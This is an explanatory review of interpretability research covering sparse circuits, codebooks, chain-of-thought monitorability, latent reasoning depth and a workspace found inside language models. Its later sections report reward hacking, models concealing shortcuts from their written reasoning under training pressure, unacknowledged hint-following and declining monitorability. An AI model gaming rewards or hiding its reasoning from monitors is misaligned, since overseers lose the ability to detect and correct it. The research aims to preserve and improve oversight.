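A feature is hard to spread over many neurons if each neuron has only a few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code with nearly all their weights set to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Weights are the parameters that multiply a layer's inputs, so a weight of zero is a missing connection. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training.

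In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. When 1 in 500 is non-zero, a neuron that could have had 2,048 inputs has about four. Gao and colleagues also allow only a quarter of the activations at each point to be non-zero. One part stays dense, a table that adjusts each prediction using only the latest token. The table bypasses the sparse network, but it is easy to understand because it only records which tokens tend to follow which.

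### Tracing a circuit

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node in the network an on/off switch. A node is a neuron or a single number that an attention head or neuron block reads or writes. They then trained the switches, trading off errors on the task against the number of nodes left on. Nodes that were off stayed at their average value over the training data, so they carried no information about the input.

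The remaining nodes had to reach a loss (prediction error) of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right token. Gao and colleagues measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the non-zero weights that connect its nodes.

In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds to an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. If the value is negative, the model writes a single mark.

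Another circuit determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens and checks whether the average is high enough. This suggests the circuit could fail on long lists, because two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. When Gao and colleagues made the lists longer, the whole model, not just the isolated circuit, began to close nested lists wrongly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting an unfamiliar error is better evidence of understanding than a clear diagram of the circuit. However, Gao and colleagues traced only three circuits by hand, and chose them because they looked simple.

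### Size, capability and cost

Circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller across the tasks than those in a dense model that predicted the training text about equally well. Removing a circuit made the model much worse at that circuit's task, so the task depended on those nodes.

Sparsity reduces capability. In a model of fixed total size, leaving fewer weights non-zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Gao and colleagues improved both by making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made circuits larger. The researchers found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists this as a challenge.

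Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on anything else. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it infeasible to train the most capable models as sparse models. A team member's post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes having to train a special model as a downside the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

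### Whether the circuits match the model

A replication on simple stories, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, also found smaller circuits in sparse models, clearly on two of three tasks and less consistently on the third. But it gives reasons to doubt that these circuits show how the whole model works. One test used a nonsense task in which the "right" answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

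Pruning can create abilities like this because it removes nodes selectively. Suppose three nodes contribute +5, −5 and +1 to an answer, so the whole model's total is +1. Removing the −5 node raises the total to +6.

In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people. Pruning used only examples with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the whole model gave the correct word an average probability of 81 per cent, but many of the circuits gave it almost none because they relied on the second person's gender.

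These tests set removed nodes to zero instead of their average value, which gave smaller circuits but may have made the problem worse. With averages, even the "he" or "she" task needed about 100 nodes. The post attributes the problem to the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is promising. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass stricter tests of faithfulness.

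Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing tasks and pruning altogether. They delete one weight at a time and see which predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, and they score the rule on new text:

score = min(*r*, 1 − *s*)

Here *r* is the share of the damage repaired by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and *s* is the share repaired by restoring it everywhere else. If *r* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.1, the score is 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A rule also fails if it applies to more than half of all tokens, since a rule that always applied would explain nothing.

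About 15 per cent of the non-zero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models reliably passed. In a pair of models trained on stories, 9.6 per cent passed in the sparse model and 1.5 per cent in the dense one. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier to understand, but most still have no short explanation.

### Codebook features

The second design restricts the vectors and leaves the connections dense. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, add a list of learned vectors, called codes, at points inside an already trained transformer. Each activation vector *a* is compared with every code, and the network replaces it with the sum of the *k* codes closest to it in direction:

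*a* → *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ

Suppose *k* is 1 and the codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The vectors (3, 1) and (3, 0.5) both become (1, 0), so the difference between them is lost. Because a code is either on or off, it prevents the leakage that occurs when a concept bottleneck encodes a bird's species in the difference between 0.71 and 0.74. A network could still carry unexpected information in combinations of codes.

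Tamkin and colleagues then train the whole network further so it adapts to the codes. They tested this on a 410-million-parameter model, using Wikipedia text and lists of 10,000 codes.

| Model | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codes | 50.52% |
| 64 codes for each attention head | 48.44% |
| 8 codes for each attention head | 46.68% |
| 100 codes for each neuron block | 42.47% |
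| 160 million parameters, no codes | 46.75% |

With eight codes per head, the model performed about as well as an ordinary model less than half its size. It generated text at about half the original speed, even with a fast method for searching the list of codes.

The codes' meaning is clearest in a task with a known answer. Tamkin and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences that moved between 100 numbered states. Each neuron block had only 128 neurons, but the model developed codes for individual states and for hundreds of combinations of a state and the digit after it. When a state's code was active, the sequence was in that state 97.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best matching neuron. Replacing the codes with those of another state made the model predict what would follow that other state. But this model used only one code at each point,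 and 63.65 per cent of the moves it generated were valid, compared with 96.77 per cent without codes. Allowing 128 codes at each point raised this to 95.82 per cent.

In the Wikipedia model, some codes responded to names beginning with B, and others to months. Tamkin and colleagues could also steer the topic of the model's text by turning codes on. Turning on codes for football raised the share of texts that mentioned football from 7.5 to 95 per cent. They tested steering only for topics, which they identified by simple keywords.

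Later results with codes are mixed. In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that learns by trial and error in a simulated world. Its codes had inconsistent meanings and did little to separate concepts. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses codes to describe a language model's activations. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) turns written reasoning into a sequence of codes and trains a decoder to turn them back into text.

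### Sparse autoencoders and the senses of "small"

Both designs resemble sparse autoencoders, which also use long lists of vectors of which only a few are active at once. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild a finished model's activation vectors from a few entries in its list, but the model itself runs as before, so it can still use information the autoencoder leaves out. A network with codebooks has to run on the codes, so researchers know exactly what passed through them, but they are studying a new and usually weaker network.

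*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tested how well such descriptions match a model whose internal units were known. The small model, trained on children's stories, lets only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each block be active at once. Its neurons were much easier to describe than those of an equally wide dense model. Given a description of a neuron, a language model predicted whether it would be active with 86.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.7 per cent for the dense model and 50 per cent for guessing.

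They then trained a sparse autoencoder on one of its blocks and looked for the closest match to each neuron's output vector. The average similarity was 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to reproduce a block's output from its input, reached 0.709. Transcoders can also be misleading. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a small logic model, a transcoder spanning several layers represented the model's multi-step reasoning as a sum of single steps.

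These methods are small in different senses.

| Method | Few dimensions | Few active at once | Few bits | Few links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | No | Only mildly | No | Yes |
| Codebook features | No | Yes | Yes, at each list | No |
| Sparse autoencoder (description only) | No | Yes | No | No |

A weight-sparse model can still pass a lot of information, since a quarter of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each is 8,192 bits. Codebooks carry much less, because eight codes chosen from 10,000 hold only 91 bits. But the Wikipedia model has 16 attention heads per layer, each with its own codebook, so a layer can pass up to 1,456 bits per token. The neuron blocks in that version have no codebooks, and the residual stream bypasses the ones in the heads. The codes therefore limit what each head can add, but not all the information the model can use to reason.

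### From toy tasks to large models

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to study an existing dense one, along with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark and sent the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers.

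Another approach, which takes less compute, is to make part of an already trained model sparse. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) put a gate on every attention link between tokens, then trained the model to close as many gates as possible while keeping its loss near a target. OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, kept only 0.44 per cent of its links, while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. In the tasks they tested on OLMo-7B and the smaller GPT-2, circuits had 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. The neuron blocks stayed dense, so the method simplifies how tokens share information but not what the model does with it.

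In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) study a larger model without retraining it. They approximate a dense weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones, and test this on a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B. Like a sparse autoencoder, the method describes the model without constraining it.

Ordinary models may also be less tangled than researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B almost fully explained how it chose between singular and plural verbs. A sparse autoencoder needs about as many units. This finding doesn't contradict the 16-fold difference, because they counted neurons rather than edges, but it weakens the case for using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute on a sparse model to study simple tasks.

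Choosing a verb or a quotation mark takes very little reasoning. In a comment on leogao's announcement, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind important decisions, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons and attention channels. Circuits become harder to trace even among the toy tasks. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, while those of the bracket circuit have 283. The parts of the bracket circuit left out of the simplified account have another 1,217.

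Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. They still hope that large models use some of the same small mechanisms as sparse ones. The error with long lists is some evidence that dense models do so when they are about as capable as the sparse models. To study a behaviour such as deception, they suggest training a sparse model with bridges on that narrow range of behaviour alone. Researchers would still have to show that the large model reaches its decisions in the same way as the sparse one.

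## Written reasoning as a bottleneck

Large language models already do much of their harder reasoning in a form people can read. A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer, such as the partial products in a long multiplication. Users first got models to do this by asking them to think step by step. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write at length before they answer or act, and mostly reward them for the result. The chain of thought has two features of a global workspace, though nobody designed it as one. The model adds one small item at a time, and it can read what it has added at every later step.

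### How much a token can carry

To write a token, the model gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. With a vocabulary of 100,000, that choice carries at most

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits

or about 17. A residual-stream vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. The model would have to write nearly 4,000 tokens to pass on as much as one such vector can hold.

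Ordinary text stays well below the 17-bit limit, because a token with probability *p* carries only log₂(1/*p*) bits. If a reader is 99 per cent sure that "America" comes after "the United States of", the word adds about 0.01 bits. An even choice between "left" and "right" adds one bit. Tokens would carry the full 17 bits only if all 100,000 were equally likely at every step, which would produce gibberish. The figure for the vector is also an upper limit, and networks probably use only part of it.

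The channel is narrow at each step but not over a whole answer. A chain of 10,000 tokens can carry up to 166,000 bits, which exceeds the capacity of two of those vectors and is far more than anyone can keep in mind while checking the chain.

### What has to pass through the words

A transformer also keeps internal vectors for every earlier token, and attention lets it use them when processing later tokens. A model can therefore work something out while reading a question and use it 500 tokens later without ever writing it down.

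The bypass is limited because information inside the network only moves up through the layers. At the current token, layer 10 can use layer 9's outputs from earlier tokens, but layer 1 cannot use layer 32's. Only the written token carries information from the top of the network back to the bottom.

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before, and a model with 32 layers can do one step per layer. The model can do only 32 steps before it has to write something, so it must write at least three intermediate results to finish the task. A result that needs more than 17 bits takes several tokens. If the 100 steps are independent, the model may be able to do many of them side by side in a single layer.

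*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) concludes that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks. (Writing out the steps also makes a model depend less on its J-space.) The paper adds that people can understand this text by default, because models first learn to write by imitating people. The second claim does not follow from the first, because a model that must put information in the text could in principle give the words private meanings, which would be a form of leakage.

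How much a model can do between tokens depends on its architecture. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) breaks the model's computation into simple operations on one or two numbers. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest series of these operations between one readable token and the next, where each operation needs the result of the one before. For example, adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because the first step can add two pairs at once and the second adds their sums. Adding 4,096 numbers has a depth of 12.

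Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has a depth of at most 11,662 at its maximum text length, meaning it can do at most that many operations in a row without writing. The limit for the version with 1 billion parameters is 4,490. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its limit is only about 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the larger model's limit.

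These depth figures are useful mainly for comparing designs, and developers can calculate them before training. They are not counts of thoughts, since even a simple inference may take hundreds of additions and multiplications. They also leave out width, the amount of computation the model does in parallel at each level.

### Whether the words reflect the reasoning

A chain of thought can look complete and still omit what decided the answer. To test for this, researchers usually ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a misleading hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer B. If the hint makes the model switch to B, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

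Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models this way in 2025. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the models mentioned relying on hints less than 20 per cent of the time. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, found a much higher rate in 12 models with publicly available weights. In 88.2 per cent of the 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint, it acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought, its answer or both. The two studies tested different models and may have counted different things as an acknowledgement, so the gap doesn't show how much models have improved.

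Young also found that models often acknowledged a hint in the chain of thought but not in the answer. Someone who read only the answers would have missed more than half of the cases in which a hint influenced the model. For hints that Young classes as unethical, models acknowledged the hint in the chain of thought alone in 62.7 per cent of cases. When the hint was a professor's opinion, they acknowledged it in both places 58.8 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an extreme case, GPT-OSS-120B, which mentioned hints in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Those figures come from counting keywords, so they are approximate.

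A model may also acknowledge an influence without explaining how it reached its answer. If it notes that a professor favours B and then gives a chemical argument for B, the reader can't tell which of the two mattered. Researchers can test whether a written step affects the answer by changing that step, much as He and Wu changed the messages in a workspace. For example, if a model working out 12 × 7 + 5 has written "12 × 7 = 84", researchers can change the 84 to 94. If the model then answers 99, it is using the text. If it still answers 89, it probably computed the result some other way or noticed the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors in this way and finds that how much the text affects the answer depends on the difficulty of the task.

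Another test checks a prediction based on the explanation. If a model writes that it chose supplier A because of the price, raising A's price enough should change the model's choice. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes such tests and suggests that developers could also use them as a training objective.

Hint tests may make written reasoning look less useful than it is, because a model can follow a hint by just copying a letter, which takes almost no reasoning and no writing. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues instead studied tasks that a model could do well only with a chain of thought. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that models then struggled to do the task well without revealing in the text what they were doing. The argument about depth predicts this result, since the model needed the text to do the task.

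*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes the same pattern in other studies, and adds that a chain of thought can be "performative", meaning that the model reaches an answer early but keeps writing as though it hadn't. The paper also cites the view that the text is best seen as stored intermediate work rather than an explanation. Similarly, a person may need their notes to finish a long calculation, but the notes may not show anyone else why each step was there.

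The most capable models seem to be disclosing less in their written reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which calls the decrease "substantial" and finds it at most output lengths. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else. OpenAI also notes that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection.

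OpenAI also describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own coding work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, but if the flags depended partly on reading the chain of thought, it may also have received fewer because it disclosed less there.

### Latent reasoning

Latent reasoning removes the bottleneck by letting a model carry its internal vectors from one step to the next. The best-known early design is Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues built at Meta and described in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). An ordinary model turns its final vector into a token, then turns the token back into a vector for the next step. Coconut feeds the final vector straight back in. In a model whose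 vectors contain 4,096 numbers, this raises the limit on what passes between steps from 17 bits to 65,536.

Coconut learns to reason in vectors in stages. Training starts with problems that have written solutions, then gradually replaces the written steps with vectors until the model writes only the answer.

Hao and colleagues found that a vector could represent several possible next steps at once. In a maze with three corridors, a model that writes "take the left corridor" has to backtrack if that corridor is a dead end. Coconut can keep all three options open and drop the bad ones later. It beat written reasoning on certain logic problems that require a lot of search, and offered a better trade-off between accuracy and computation. The advantage makes sense for these problems, where an early wrong choice does the most harm, but it isn't evidence that vectors are better for reasoning in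 general.

Later designs widen the channel in other ways. *Soft Thinking*, as *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes it, feeds back a mixture of tokens weighted by probability. If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4, the next input is

0.6 × *e*(left) + 0.4 × *e*(right)

where *e* is the vector for each word. A design called CODI trains a silent model to match the internal vectors of a model that writes its steps out. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that this encourages the silent model to keep the same sequence of steps, which could make it somewhat easier to follow, though a reader still has no text to check.

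Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, repeat some of their layers. Jonas Geiping and colleagues proposed one in 2025 that can vary the number of repetitions, so it can use more computation on a hard problem without writing more text. Adding a loop can be a small change, since sixty layers run twice have about the same depth as 120 layers run once. But once the loop is there, a developer can easily raise the number of repetitions to ten or a hundred.

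These designs have very different effects on depth. The figures below show each design's effect on a model as deep as Gemma 3 27B, assuming the vectors are unreadable.

| Design | What passes from step to step | Longest computation without readable text |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, 1,000 tokens | One token | About 11,700 |
| All layers looped 4 times for each token | One token | About 47,000 |
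| Latent reasoning, 1,000 steps | A whole vector | About 11.7 million |

With written reasoning, depth stays at 11,700 however long the chain is, because each token restarts the count, whereas nothing restarts it in latent reasoning. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) measure depth slightly differently in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* and find no open-weight model with written reasoning above 17,000. They also find that depth has grown slowly in recent years, so a switch to latent reasoning would break sharply from the trend.

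The measure depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model is 28.6 times as deep as the corresponding ordinary model if people cannot read what passes between rounds, and 1.1 times as deep if they can. The same question applies to Coconut's vectors, because researchers can sometimes translate a vector into the tokens it most resembles. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether that would be enough for the vectors to count as readable.

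Sheffield and colleagues give a stricter rule. They count a point in the network as a readable bottleneck only if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, the possible outputs at that point have not grown beyond that material, and the model still treats those outputs as the same kind of data. The rule excludes *Soft Thinking*, because a blend of "left" and "right" is not a word. It also excludes *Abstract Chain-of-Thought*, a 2026 design in which the model reasons in new symbols added to its vocabulary.

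That last exclusion shows that readability has little to do with narrowness. Adding 1,000 invented symbols to a vocabulary of 100,000 raises the capacity of a token by about 0.01 bits, but a reader could not understand a chain of thought written in those symbols. The small channel forces some of the reasoning out of the network and into text, and people can read that text because the models learned to write from human writing.

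The rule counts a model's written reasoning as readable even if further training turns it into garbled shorthand, because Sheffield and colleagues wanted a measure that developers can determine before training. A low depth therefore shows that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but not that anyone can understand them.

Changes made for other reasons have already added some depth. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, uses layers with a fixed-size memory, which limits recall. This memory also gives the model a way around the bottleneck of written reasoning, because each update builds on the last, allowing longer computations that never appear as text. Sheffield and colleagues consider this somewhat concerning. They attribute the high figure for another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to a flaw in their definition, because that figure comes from long series of operations that involve very little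 computation.

Depth might also help explain why Astra discloses less. Sheffield and colleagues cite reports that Astra may be a looped transformer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of the company's current leading models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, if those were shallower than GPT-4. They consider the cause unclear.

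### What training pressure does to the words

Training can alter what a model writes even without a change in architecture. Developers who see a model planning to cheat may be tempted to penalise it for writing such plans. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of training directly on a model's chain of thought, using a small run in which the model sometimes engaged in reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without really doing it, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

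Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to shortcuts in the chain of thought | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest a shortcut | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the model by its words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the 26 per cent rise applied directly to that number. The number of shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Its use of words about cheating fell much more steeply than that, perhaps because it used fewer or vaguer words even when it mentioned a shortcut.

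A small example shows how a penalty on the words could have this effect. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, mentioning it in the reasoning loses 0.5, and an honest attempt earns 1 point 40 per cent of the time. The honest attempt then averages 0.4 points, the shortcut with a mention earns 0.5, and the shortcut without one earns 1. Training therefore favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it. If the penalty reliably applied to the shortcut itself, the model would gain nothing by leaving out the mention.

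This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. A comparable run provides some evidence that the pressure on the chain of thought was responsible. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which took place after Google had stopped making the chain of thought visible during training.

Training can also affect the chain of thought indirectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parameters produce the chain of thought and the answer, so training a model to give agreeable answers may make its reasoning more agreeable too. Training only for correct results doesn't reward legible English, and earlier research found that models trained this way can drift away from it.

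Training can also make written reasoning more revealing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trains models to write chains of thought that help a reader predict the models' behavior, and reports improvements both in models whose reasoning had become less revealing and in models whose reasoning had not. It distinguishes three ways reading can fail: the text lacks the information, the text contains it in a form nobody can follow, or the text is clear and the reader still gets it wrong. The Google run mainly produced the first kind of failure, which a better reader cannot fix. It is still unknown whether the gains from this training would last through further training.

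### A useful and fragile property

Korbak and roughly forty co-authors, including Bengio and Pachocki, argue that developers should use this readability and try to preserve it. They give two reasons why a chain of thought may be revealing. A model may need to write its reasoning down because the task is too long to do internally, or it may simply tend to write it down. The tendency is helpful but less dependable than the need, because a change in training could remove it.

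There is good evidence that reading a model's written reasoning helps. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written "Let's hack" before doing so, and an automated monitor that reads the reasoning can catch more misbehaviour than one that sees only the model's actions. Researchers have also found broken tests by reading how models reacted to them. The reasoning doesn't have to be complete to be useful in these ways. If a harmful plan took 20 actions and each had an independent 20 per cent chance of a revealing remark, the chance of at least one would be about 99 per cent. The real figure could be much lower, because whatever keeps a model from mentioning one action may well keep it from mentioning the others.

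Fazl Barez and colleagues argued in 2025 that a chain of thought is not guaranteed to match how the model reached its decision. *Position* cites them in calling such text imprecise, fragile and misleading as a monitoring tool. Korbak and colleagues accept much of this. They write that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the harmful reasoning internally, and they warn against a false sense of security.

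The disagreement is therefore about whether the most serious harms require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of them probably do, especially those that require planning ahead, but call it an open question. Some harmful actions, such as deleting the wrong database, take no planning, and quick decisions like these could cause more damage as people give AI systems more responsibility. Models are also getting better at doing tasks without writing out their reasoning, so fewer tasks will require written reasoning.

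A strict rule against training a model's reasoning directly would help protect the chain of thought, but such training might make the model reason more safely. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer could reasonably accept slightly less revealing reasoning in return for much better alignment. They recommend that developers measure how revealing the reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers also report depth, since it can indicate a problem before a model exists.

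*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes a higher standard for a formal safety argument, which would need evidence that a model cannot cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought and that its written reasoning has stayed readable through training. If the reasoning is no longer in readable text, another model would have to translate it. Preserving readable chains of thought is still a core research goal for OpenAI, but it concludes from Astra's results that developers also need ways to examine models without relying on what the models write.

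## The workspace found inside trained language models

A chain of thought contains only the reasoning that a model writes down, but models also reason silently in the residual stream. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic described a workspace-like structure in the residual stream that nobody had designed. They looked for internal representations that a model could put into words if asked, and found that these representations also carry many of the intermediate steps in silent reasoning. They ran most of their tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key ones on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

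### The Jacobian lens

To choose a token, a transformer multiplies the residual-stream vector from its last layer by a fixed matrix, *W*, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Earlier layers represent things differently, so multiplying their vectors by *W* often produces nonsense. The Jacobian lens adds a translation step. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, and this one records how much each number in the final vector would change if a number in the earlier vector changed slightly:

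*J* = E[∂*z*ₛ / ∂*h*ₜ], for *s* ≥ *t*

Here *h*ₜ is the vector at token position *t* in the layer under study, and *z*ₛ is the final vector at that position or a later one. E is an average over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text. Each layer has its own *J*. To read a vector *h*, researchers compute

softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

where norm rescales the vector as the model itself does, and then list the tokens with the highest scores.

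The averaging removes effects specific to one text. Suppose raising one entry of *h* by 0.01 raises the eventual score for "spider" by 0.03 in one passage and by 0.01 in another. The average rate is 2, so the lens counts that entry towards "spider". If the same change raised the score by 0.03 in one passage and lowered it by 0.03 in the other, the average rate would be zero.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and applies *W* directly. It agrees with the Jacobian lens in late layers but often gives meaningless fragments in earlier ones. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, so it tends to give the answer without the intermediate steps. On a question with the answer "red" and the unstated intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the network, while the Jacobian lens gave "Mars" first. The Jacobian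 lens recovered known intermediate steps more reliably than the other two methods on all six sets of test prompts.

### From the lens to the J-space

The lens gives each token its own vector, *v*, a direction that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so mixtures of these vectors could match almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, and no negative amounts:

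*h* ≈ *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*v*ₖ, with every *a* ≥ 0

The J-space is the set of all vectors that such a mixture can produce exactly, usually with *k* no higher than 25.

Suppose the residual stream had two dimensions, the vocabulary had three tokens with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and *k* were 1. The activation (3, 4) would lie in the J-space, because it is five times the third vector. The closest match in the J-space to (4, 3) would be 4.8 times the third vector, or (2.88, 3.84). The remainder, (1.12, −0.84), would lie outside the J-space.

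Only a few of the vectors are active at once, but in the layers where the J-space carries meaningful content, the full set spreads over most of the residual stream's dimensions.

### How much it holds

The lens produces almost nothing coherent in the first third of the network. Workspace-like content appears about 38 per cent of the way through, and in roughly the last 8 per cent the readout is mostly the next token.

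To estimate capacity, Gurnee and colleagues measured how many J-lens vectors they could add to the mixture before another one helped no more than a random direction. The median was about 25. After subtracting what random directions could explain, those vectors never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the choice of which 25 are active could carry about 330 bits, as much as 20 written tokens. The real figure must be much lower, because the active tokens are often related.

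Dehaene and Naccache thought 25 was high compared with the three or four slots usually estimated for people, and suggested that many of the tokens describe facets of the same thing. A test with word lists supports this suggestion. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were in the J-space at once across all workspace layers, and only one or two were in any single layer. When all 80 words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared in the J-space within the first few words, including words the model had not read yet. After the list switched to another category, the old words disappeared within a few words. So the model seems to have been representing "animals" through many animal words rather than memorising the list.

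The J-space also has trouble with two tasks at once if one is demanding. In one experiment, the model was told to think about other things while it copied a sentence about a painting. It could represent both citrus fruits and farm animals at the same token, but when it had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2, it rarely represented a fruit and the answer at the same token. The answer came near the top of the readout in 72 per cent of these trials, compared with 95 per cent when arithmetic was the only extra task.

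According to Dehaene and Naccache, information enters the brain's workspace through "ignition", a sudden all-or-nothing jump in activity. They pointed out that an early draft of Gurnee and colleagues' paper had not shown this, and proposed testing it with ambiguous input. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it settled near one country or the other, even when the two were blended almost equally. This resembles ignition, and most of the evidence for it doesn't depend on the lens. Dehaene and Naccache welcomed the result but still don't consider ignition fully demonstrated.

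### Swapping one concept for another

A readout could simply reflect reasoning that happens elsewhere. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged two concepts inside the model and let it continue. If an activation contains 5 units of the "spider" vector and 1 unit of the "ant" vector, the swap produces

*h*′ = *h* − 4*v*(spider) + 4*v*(ant)

which contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and is otherwise the same. They usually made the swap at every token position, across a range of layers.

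| Task | Swap | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
| Capital of France | France → China | Paris | Beijing |
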